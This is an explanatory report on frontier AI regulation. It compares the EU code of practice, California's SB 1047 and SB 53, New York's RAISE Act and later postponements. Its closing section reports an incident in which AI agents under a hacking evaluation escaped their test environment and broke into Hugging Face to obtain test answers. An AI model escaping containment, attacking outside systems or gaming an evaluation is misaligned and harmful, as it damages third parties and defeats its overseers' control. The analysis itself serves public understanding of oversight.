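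**Safeguards.** Safety measures must be "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning they still work when people try to get round them. The code suggests measures such as filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, or giving access to vetted users first, but leaves the choice to the developer.

The rules on security are much more specific. A signatory must protect its models against threats including insiders and a team of roughly ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. The listed measures include a register of every copy of an unreleased model's weights, strong encryption, background checks and reviews of access at least every six months. A developer can replace a listed measure only with one that achieves the same objective. Security is one area where the code, rather than the developer,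 sets the minimum standard, although the code doesn't explicitly name hostile states, the most capable attackers. A model is exempt from these rules if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download.

**Report to the AI Office.** Before putting a model on the market, the developer must write a report that justifies its decision to proceed and lists the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The AI Office receives the reports and updates unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions.

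The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and can hand over the report on the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, and the developer provides an interim version without delay, the full report can come up to 15 business days after the public gets the model.

**Outside evaluation.** Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, it must score no higher on benchmarks than the earlier model, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This should mainly benefit smaller and cheaper models, since a clear advance in capability wouldn't qualify. But a model that has been through the full process can serve as the comparison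 for the next, so a developer might be able to avoid outside testing by making a series of small improvements.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a lot, because Christoph says very few people are qualified to assess frontier models. The AI Office seems to have noticed the issue, as its first formal requests for information, in August 2026, asked about external evaluations among other things, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

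After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

**Management and incidents.** A signatory must give named people responsibility for systemic risk, for example by appointing a senior executive to monitor risk who doesn't also run research or product development. It must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the reporting period starts once it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The code counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the signatory must report within five days.

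### The EU rules and SB 53

The EU column below describes Article 55 as the code interprets it. The AI Office will monitor whether signatories keep these commitments, while for Meta, which has not signed, they are closer to a benchmark that its own measures will have to match.

| Subject | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations, which a provider can contest; the Commission can add models | 10^26 operations |
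| Revenue test | None | Most duties apply only above $500 million a year |
| Risks | Four compulsory risks, plus any others the developer identifies | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Framework | Must be state-of-the-art | Must cover ten subjects; the developer chooses the content |
| Release of a risky model | Only if the developer judges the risk acceptable | Whatever the developer's framework allows |
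| Outside testing | Compulsory, with two exceptions | Optional; the developer describes its approach |
| Security | Listed measures or equivalents | The developer describes its own measures |
| Report on a new model | Detailed, for the AI Office | Shorter, for the public |
| Theft of model weights | Report within five days | Report only if it leads to death or injury |

SB 53 requires more publication than the EU rules do. Under the code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office learns much more than any Californian official, but researchers and journalists in Europe depend on it to use that information. In practice, they can read what the same companies publish for California.

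California also has firmer rules for whistleblowers, even after late amendments narrowed them. The code mentions not retaliating against staff only as one example of a healthy risk culture. A general EU directive gives staff in Europe some protection, but the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought it insufficient and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel. The Commission has since set one up, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

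### Who sets the bar

The EU rules require developers to do more than SB 53 does. Signatories to the code must test their models in particular ways, bring in outsiders, secure their weights against a defined attacker, and hold back any model whose risks they judge unacceptable. It is unclear how much this changes what the leading companies do, because many of them already did some of these things. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work aligns with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

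As in California, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but in Europe the Commission can challenge that decision. Article 55 requires the company to mitigate systemic risks whatever its framework contains, so the Commission can argue that a company followed its framework and still broke the law. The Commission has had formal enforcement powers since August 2026, though providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini.

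That argument will be difficult to win while words like "acceptable" and "appropriate" have no agreed meaning. The Commission can make them more precise through guidance, and it has started with the rules on management. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, analyses how developers should divide responsibility for risk and gives them a detailed checklist. Similar guidance on acceptable risk would constrain developers much more but be much harder to write, because the Commission would have to say how dangerous a model may be before a company must keep it off the market.

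## What was removed from frontier AI bills before they passed?

Successive drafts of frontier AI bills show which duties legislators considered and dropped, though dropping a duty matters only if it would have changed what developers did. In 2024 California legislators tried to let the state, rather than the developer, judge whether a model was too dangerous to release. Senator Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and neither California nor New York now has such a rule.

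### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It required developers, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check compliance.

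The developer then had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with limited human supervision. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond training and evaluation.

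Three other duties helped the state oversee developers. From January 2026, an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents had to examine the developer's compliance every year. The developer had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of model weights or a model acting on its own. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, which SB 53 does not require.

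SB 1047 held developers to a standard of "reasonable care", which courts already use to decide whether someone was negligent. A court could consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. A developer could therefore follow its own protocol fully and still break the law. Developer B in the earlier example, which promised only a review by its own senior staff, would have been at risk under SB 1047 but complies with SB 53.

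By then the bill had already lost a good deal. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed in April would have set up a state body to oversee the development of these models. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five more amended versions between June and late August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains the largest set of changes on behalf of an advocacy group that supported the bill:

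- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where they previously had to give "reasonable assurance" that it wouldn't happen.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- False statements to the state no longer carried the penalty for perjury.
- The planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared. An existing agency took over its main tasks, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.
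- Developers had to record their specific tests before release, instead of planning them before training.

Some of the August amendments made the bill stricter. They required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and required the state to write binding rules for auditors.

Developers of open models, whose weights anybody can download, had particular reasons to object, since they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The legislature amended the bill in June to address this, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, and the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. In August Wiener added a rule that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an existing model wouldn't count as its developer, so a startup that spent $2 million adapting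 a large open model would have had no duties under the bill.

The protocol of a company that released its model's weights still had to address the risk that other people would modify the model after release, for instance by removing its safeguards. Unlike a developer that keeps its weights private, the company couldn't limit such changes, so the duty of care would have weighed more heavily on open models. In Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said that he had addressed the industry's core concerns and made adjustments for the open-source community, though he had not made every change people requested.

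### The veto

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence and worried about curtailing innovation in a state that he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

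Newsom's veto message contains no specific objection to audits, shutdown capability or the ban on unreasonably risky releases. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which fits poorly with his stated reasons for the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its revenue test excludes more companies, so it covers small but dangerous models no better than SB 1047 would have. It does fit his call for evidence, since it grew out of the working group he set up after the veto. But its consequences for bad actors are lighter than those in SB 1047.

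Industry opposition probably explains part of the gap. The news outlet CalMatters reports that several of the largest developers, though not all, fiercely opposed SB 1047. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) attributes the veto directly to the tech industry's objections. Pho adds that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill. It is impossible to tell from Newsom's veto message how much any of this influenced him.

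### SB 53 grew before it shrank

Early versions of SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed that smaller bill 37 to 0. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency rules, which his office said would codify voluntary agreements that leading developers had already made.

An Assembly committee then made the bill stricter despite the technology industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Its main addition was a yearly independent audit of whether each developer had complied with its own protocol. The audits would start only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly's July analysis. The committee's version also required developers to disclose whether they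 could shut down their models in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability.

By early September, legislators had removed the audits. The California Assembly's analysis for a hearing on 11 September lists more than a dozen changes and explains that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Several of these changes were significant, as a comparison of the July and September texts shows.

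- **Penalties.** The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- **Stolen weights.** In July a developer had to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. By September it had to do so only if the access led to death or injury.
- **Loss of control.** Damage to property was enough to require a report in July, but not in September.
- **Deceptive models.** The July text covered any deception that a model used to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it. The September text added the condition that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.
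- **In-house models.** Developers would have had to publish their assessments of the risks from using their own models. They now send confidential summaries to the state.
- **Release decisions.** A developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons. It would also have had to disclose how long outside testers had had access to the model and whether it had limited what they could say.
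- **Whistleblowers.** Contractors lost their protection.

The September text also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July definition covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the September text dropped "scheme" and "course of conduct". The ten thousand scams in the earlier example, each too small to count alone, might well have qualified as a scheme under the July definition.

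Two changes made the bill stricter. The threshold for deaths and serious injuries fell from more than 100 people to more than 50. The bill also now expressly required developers to comply with their frameworks, while the July text had only required them to "implement" their protocols.

Legislators had little time to consider the amended bill. The amendments were published late in the week before the hearing, and the committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have updated their positions. The Assembly passed the bill the day after the hearing by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes on 13 September by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

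The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended, and Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology lobbying weakened the law, and the committee's own explanation supports this. The analysis doesn't match each cut to the group that asked for it, so it isn't clear which cuts the frontier developers wanted.

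### New York signed one law and kept another

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers had to adopt a safety protocol before releasing a model, review it every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The June text also required appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create such a risk. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

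Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to replace much of it. New York governors often sign a bill in return for a "chapter amendment" that the legislature passes soon afterwards. The law firm Davis Polk calls the changes a condition of her approval. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Hochul's statement that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement".

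Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Until then, the stricter text was formally the law of New York, although everyone involved expected it to be replaced. National Law Review had already analysed the agreed version instead of the enacted one by 2 January.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of the act with California's wording. The amendment removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, a ban that California's law does not contain. It also limited the main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's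 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's final act is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. Large developers must publish their frameworks, and they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases. The maximum penalty for a repeat offender is three times California's. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the act, while California relies on bodies that also have other duties. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the final act "narrower and less punitive" than the June version, but still one of the most consequential state laws on AI safety.

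New York aligned its law with California's so that companies wouldn't have to follow two sets of rules, which was a reasonable aim. It was also legislating under pressure from Washington, since the White House had just issued an executive order against state AI laws. The California rules it copied were so light because of the bargaining in Sacramento in the summer of 2025.

### The European drafts

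The EU's cuts are harder to trace to particular objections. The independent experts published three drafts of the code of practice, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text in July 2025. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research as systemic risks, but neither is among the four risks that the final code requires every signatory to consider. The March draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who reported systemic risks. The final code mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture.

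The basic structure survived, including outside evaluation and the rule against proceeding with a model whose risks are unacceptable, perhaps partly because the experts were interpreting duties already in the AI Act, which they had no power to delete. American legislators can remove any duty from a bill before it passes.

A larger European loss was the AI Liability Directive, which was separate from the code. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system to behave as it did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The directive wasn't written for frontier models, but it would have given injured people some of the leverage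 that the AI Act gives only to regulators.

### What survived

The table compares the American bills. The SB 1047 column covers changes up to the text Newsom vetoed. The SB 53 column compares the signed law with SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft, and the RAISE column compares the amended act with the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
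| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Kept, but with a weaker duty of care | Removed | Removed |
| Ability to shut a model down | Weakened: only copies the developer controls | Removed | Not in the June version |
| Independent audits | Kept: yearly from 2026 | Removed | Not in the June version |
| Penalties | Weakened: only after harm or an imminent threat | Weakened: maximum cut from $10 million to $1 million | Weakened: maximums cut from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million |
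| Incident reports | Kept: within 72 hours | Weakened: 15 days, and mostly only after harm | 72-hour deadline kept |
| Dedicated state body | Weakened: division removed, board kept | Removed | Added: new office |

### Would the removed provisions have changed anything?

Opposition to these provisions doesn't prove that they would have constrained developers. Companies don't usually fight rules that place no burden on them, and Wiener made a version of this argument in February 2026, when he told an audience in Washington that opposition showed the legislation was "actually doing something". But companies also oppose laws because they dislike legal uncertainty or fear that a mild law will lead to a strict one. Two business groups opposed SB 53 even though it largely wrote down what the leading developers had already promised.

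Supporters of SB 1047 tended to describe it as modest. According to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly required companies to have a policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. If they were right, much of the bill would not have constrained companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, at least at first.

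**The release ban** was the vaguest provision, though it looks like the greatest loss. Nobody had defined how much risk was "unreasonable", so courts would have had to decide case by case, probably after something had gone wrong. The standard wasn't entirely new, though. Calvin describes reasonable care as the most common standard in existing liability law.

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that careless testing will lead to a disaster causing $500 million in losses. SB 1047 capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of that computing power, or $20 million here, so the expected penalty is $20,000. If victims could recover their losses under existing law, the expected cost of their lawsuits is already $500,000. The penalty adds only 4%, and the total is still far less than a week's delay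 would cost in the earlier example.

The attorney general's power to ask a court to stop a release might have mattered more, but only if the attorney general learned of the danger in time. Audits and incident reports could have provided that warning. The ban would have been much weaker without them, which is a reason to judge the deleted provisions together.

The **shutdown capability** requirement would probably have constrained developers very little. A company that runs a model on its own servers can normally turn it off, and the June amendment exempted copies outside the developer's control. The bill would still have required developers to decide in advance, and write down, what would lead them to shut a model down, which would have been new work for any developer that hadn't considered the question.

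**Audits** would probably have changed the most. SB 53 lets each company describe how it uses outsiders, and Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded outside evaluators only in September 2026. SB 1047 would have required audits from the start of that year, giving auditors access to unredacted documents and requiring them to list any violations they found. There may not have been enough competent auditors, since a committee of the same legislature later thought the industry needed until 2030. The audit clause removed from SB 53 would have changed nothing yet. Illinois has since passed the first American law requiring independent safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

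Wider reporting would have given California information that developers have little reason to volunteer. The July rule on stolen weights would have added less for companies that signed the EU code's safety chapter, which must report such thefts to the AI Office within five days, than for Meta, which didn't sign. A requirement to publish in-house risk assessments could have affected every large developer, although each would still have decided when to carry them out and what to redact.

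**Higher penalties** have little effect if nobody detects violations. SB 1047 was also more lenient than SB 53 toward developers that failed to publish their protocols. If the failure caused no harm or imminent threat, SB 1047 would have allowed a court order but no civil penalty, while SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million.

Wiener's view of the compromise has changed. In July 2025 he said that SB 53 struck the right balance, and in February 2026 that it would make a good national standard, though it was too soon to judge its effects. He also predicted that the audits might return under California's next governor. After AI agents attacked outside organisations that summer, he argued that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, Pho reports. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, but Newsom has moved towards his position, and in September 2026 issued an order seeking advice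 on reviving some of the vetoed bill's provisions. CalMatters's list of the measures doesn't include the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

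## Which duties have been postponed, and for whom?

Legislators can also keep a duty in a law but delay its start date. The largest such delay, the EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026, gave most of the extra time to companies other than frontier developers.

| Duty | Who owes it | First due | Now applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | | | |
| Rules for general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Model providers, including frontier developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
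| The same rules for older models | The same providers | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Makers and users of those systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | Mainly manufacturers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Providers of generative AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
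| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Providers and users | New in 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| **United States** | | | |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | January 2026 | Unchanged |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers of popular generative AI | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026, under a 2025 amendment |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
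| Illinois audits | Large frontier developers | 2027, in an earlier draft | 1 January 2028 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk systems | February 2026 | Never; a lighter law starts on 1 January 2027 |

### Who gains from the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a category separate from general-purpose models. It delayed them by 16 months for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, pricing health insurance or helping the police. The delay is 12 months for systems that are safety components of products EU law already regulates, such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

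The postponement therefore benefits employers, banks, insurers, manufacturers and the software firms that supply them. A frontier developer benefits only if it itself sells a system that the postponed duties cover.

For some high-risk systems, the delay could be permanent. The AI Act already exempted those on the market before the rules began, unless the maker significantly changes the design. The Omnibus moved the start date, so the exemption now also covers systems launched in the meantime. One sale is enough to qualify, so a company that sells a tool for sorting job applications to a single employer in November 2027 can sell the same tool to thousands more in 2028 without meeting the high-risk rules. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies considering an early launch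 that a later significant change in design will bring the system under the rules. Software changes often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption.

The Omnibus gave frontier developers less relief and added some constraints. Their chatbots and image generators were already on sale in August 2026, so they had four more months to add machine-readable marks to the output. But they also came under the new ban on sexual images, which covers a general-purpose image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such pictures with it and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office power to inspect companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models.

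One change slightly weakened the position of the code of practice. The Commission can no longer approve such codes through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts itself. The regulation's preamble explains that formal approval isn't strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. The code works as before for providers.

The Omnibus left alone the dates for general-purpose models and the start of the Commission's powers over them.

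### A year of duties without enforcement

The original act itself gave frontier developers extra time in Europe. Their duties applied to every new model from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. In between, a developer that ignored the rules was breaking the law, but the AI Office could not fine it or compel it to hand over documents.

The Commission confirmed the code of practice on 1 August 2025, the day before the general-purpose AI duties began, according to Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025). It had also just published guidelines on who must comply.

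The AI Office spent the following year talking to developers and building its own capacity. Providers gave it information about the advanced models they were developing. It also held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they could better assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers had signed the code and were carrying it out.

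The office also needed outside experts. Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) describes a scientific panel that can send the office formal alerts about models that pose systemic risks. The Commission was still taking applications for it in September 2025. The 60-member panel first met shortly before enforcement began, so it cannot have contributed much during the year. By August 2026 the office had also set up a complaints channel and appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser.

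The Commission's account doesn't name any practice that a provider changed, so it is hard to tell how much the talks achieved. The office regards talks as its "first tool of choice" and said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". If it prefers talking even when it can fine companies, the missing powers may have mattered less than they seem to. But a company has less reason to answer an awkward question when nobody can make it answer. Since August 2026, a company can be fined just for failing to comply with a request, as Wilson Sonsini points out.

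The missing powers probably mattered least to companies that had signed the code and meant to follow it. They mattered more to a company like Meta, which had refused to sign.

The longer grace period for models from before August 2025 can extend to modified versions. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a modified version shares this grace period if it was also on the market before the cut-off, but not if both it and the original came out afterwards.

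### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act was originally due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Governor Hochul signed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment that postponed it to 1 January 2027 became law only on 27 March 2026, so the original, stricter text may technically have been in force for eight days. Morrison Foerster says the later date gives developers more time to assess their obligations and comply.

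Meanwhile, the state has opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will help review their safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The delay to New York's law probably changed little about what developers publish, since California already required much the same documents. But it postponed the parts that go further than California's law, above all the shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

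Illinois's AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers do not have to hire auditors until a year later. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the audit requirement starts has 90 days before it must comply, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Law firms describe the rest of the timetable differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, while disclosures to the state and whistleblower rules start in 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, puts transparency reporting in 2028 as well.

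Colorado's AI Act was aimed at AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical treatment, not at frontier models. It would have required the makers and users of such systems to take reasonable care, the standard that California's legislators had wanted for frontier developers in SB 1047. Legislators first postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May, before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but retains duties to disclose information and keep records.

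The replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start much later because xAI has challenged Colorado's rules in court. In June 2026 LawFuel reported that a court order suspending enforcement also covered the new law. Under that order, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction after the state finishes writing its detailed rules, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court decides. Colorado could therefore also have a period, with no fixed end, when duties apply but are not enforced.

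### The reasons for delay

The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not yet in place. The act states many high-risk duties broadly and relies on the standards to specify how to meet them. Until the standards appear, each company has to pay for its own interpretation and may have to redo the work afterward. Some products also need approval from an outside assessor, and national governments were late in setting up the authorities that oversee the system. According to the preamble, keeping the August 2026 date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs.

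California postponed its AI Transparency Act for a similar reason. The act requires providers of popular generative AI to offer a free tool for detecting AI-generated content. Newsom said the law, "while well intentioned", was hard to implement, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

A critic can reply that public bodies were responsible for much of the lateness in Europe, and that people affected by AI decisions will go without protection for 16 more months as a result. The postponement also treated companies that had prepared on time worse than those that had waited. The European Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and the final regulation came into force six days before the high-risk rules were due. For the eight months in between, companies had to decide whether to spend money preparing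 for a deadline that might move.

The EU has also applied some rules before all the guidance was ready. The code of practice for general-purpose models came out 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. The Brussels Times (2026) reported that the ban on sexual images began on 2 December 2026, while the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comments until 8 January.

The high-risk rules reach far more companies, many of them small, while the strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to a handful of developers with large legal departments. A ban is also easier to follow without guidance than a long list of technical requirements. The EU could still have treated high-risk systems as it treated frontier models, by applying the duties on time and enforcing them a year later. Willing companies would have started to comply, and the authorities would have learned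 from them, but the rest would have been in breach of rules that nobody had fully explained.

The critics' best evidence is Colorado, where legislators postponed the law and then repealed it before it applied. The campaign group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that Governor Polis had expressed "reservations" when he signed the original act, so the delay gave him and the law's opponents another chance to change it. The Legal 500 advises companies not to expect a further extension in Europe because the Omnibus sets fixed dates that don't depend on the standards, but Colorado's dates were also fixed when legislators postponed them.

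The argument over audits is about whether there are enough auditors. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Didech, an Illinois legislator, said he and his colleagues were comfortable keeping the requirement because specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. Lawmakers still moved the start from 2027 to 2028. California's abandoned audit clause would not have taken effect until 2030.

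### Delays measured in model releases

Delaying a duty matters more when products change quickly. Frontier developers release models at irregular but short intervals. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by June the US Commerce Department was making the company suspend access to newer models. That four-month interval is only a rough guide because it comes from one case.

| Delay or gap | Length | Releases by one developer, at one every four months | Do frontier developers benefit? |
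|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk uses | 16 months | 4 | Only if they sell such systems |
| EU high-risk products | 12 months | 3 | Only if they sell such systems |
| EU marking of AI-generated content | 4 months | 1 | Yes, for systems already on sale |
| EU duties without enforcement | 12 months | 3 | Yes |
| EU grace period for older models | 24 months | 6 | Yes, but only for those models |
| New York's RAISE Act | 9½ months | 2 | Yes |
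| Illinois audits | 12 months | 3 | Yes |
| Colorado's AI Act | 11 months, then a lighter law | 2 or 3 | Only if they sell such systems |

The longest grace period in the table is one of the least important for frontier risk, because by August 2027 a model from July 2025 will be about six releases old and its developer may have withdrawn it. It matters more for old models that people can still download and run themselves.

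The EU's year without enforcement was shorter, but it covered new models. A developer that released models in September 2025, January 2026 and May 2026 would have launched all three before the AI Office could demand to see its tests. If it had withdrawn the first by August 2026, the office could not have enforced the rules at any time while that model was on the market.

New York's delay lasted only about two releases, but it included the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked outside organisations. Under the original text, the 72-hour reporting duty would already have applied. According to the National Law Review, the incidents the duty covered included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

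## Did the laws cover the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task without a person directing each step. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a test environment cut off from the internet. The agents got out, guessed that Hugging Face had the answers to the test, and broke in to get them, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack a real company.

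Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the incident to 9 July, during an OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests on 20 July and announced this the next day. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some access credentials, according to Mondaq, and nobody has reported any injuries.

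### California's definition of a critical safety incident

California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that the attack wasn't a critical safety incident, so SB 53 didn't oblige OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its homeland security division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Pho's article for Mission Local. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and the attack clearly falls outside three of them.

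**Stolen weights.** This part also requires a death or injury, but the agents were looking for test answers and nobody was hurt.

**Catastrophic harm.** SB 53 covers cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human supervision, as this one was, but the harm fell far short of the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Even a $10 million loss to Hugging Face would have been only 1% of the financial threshold.

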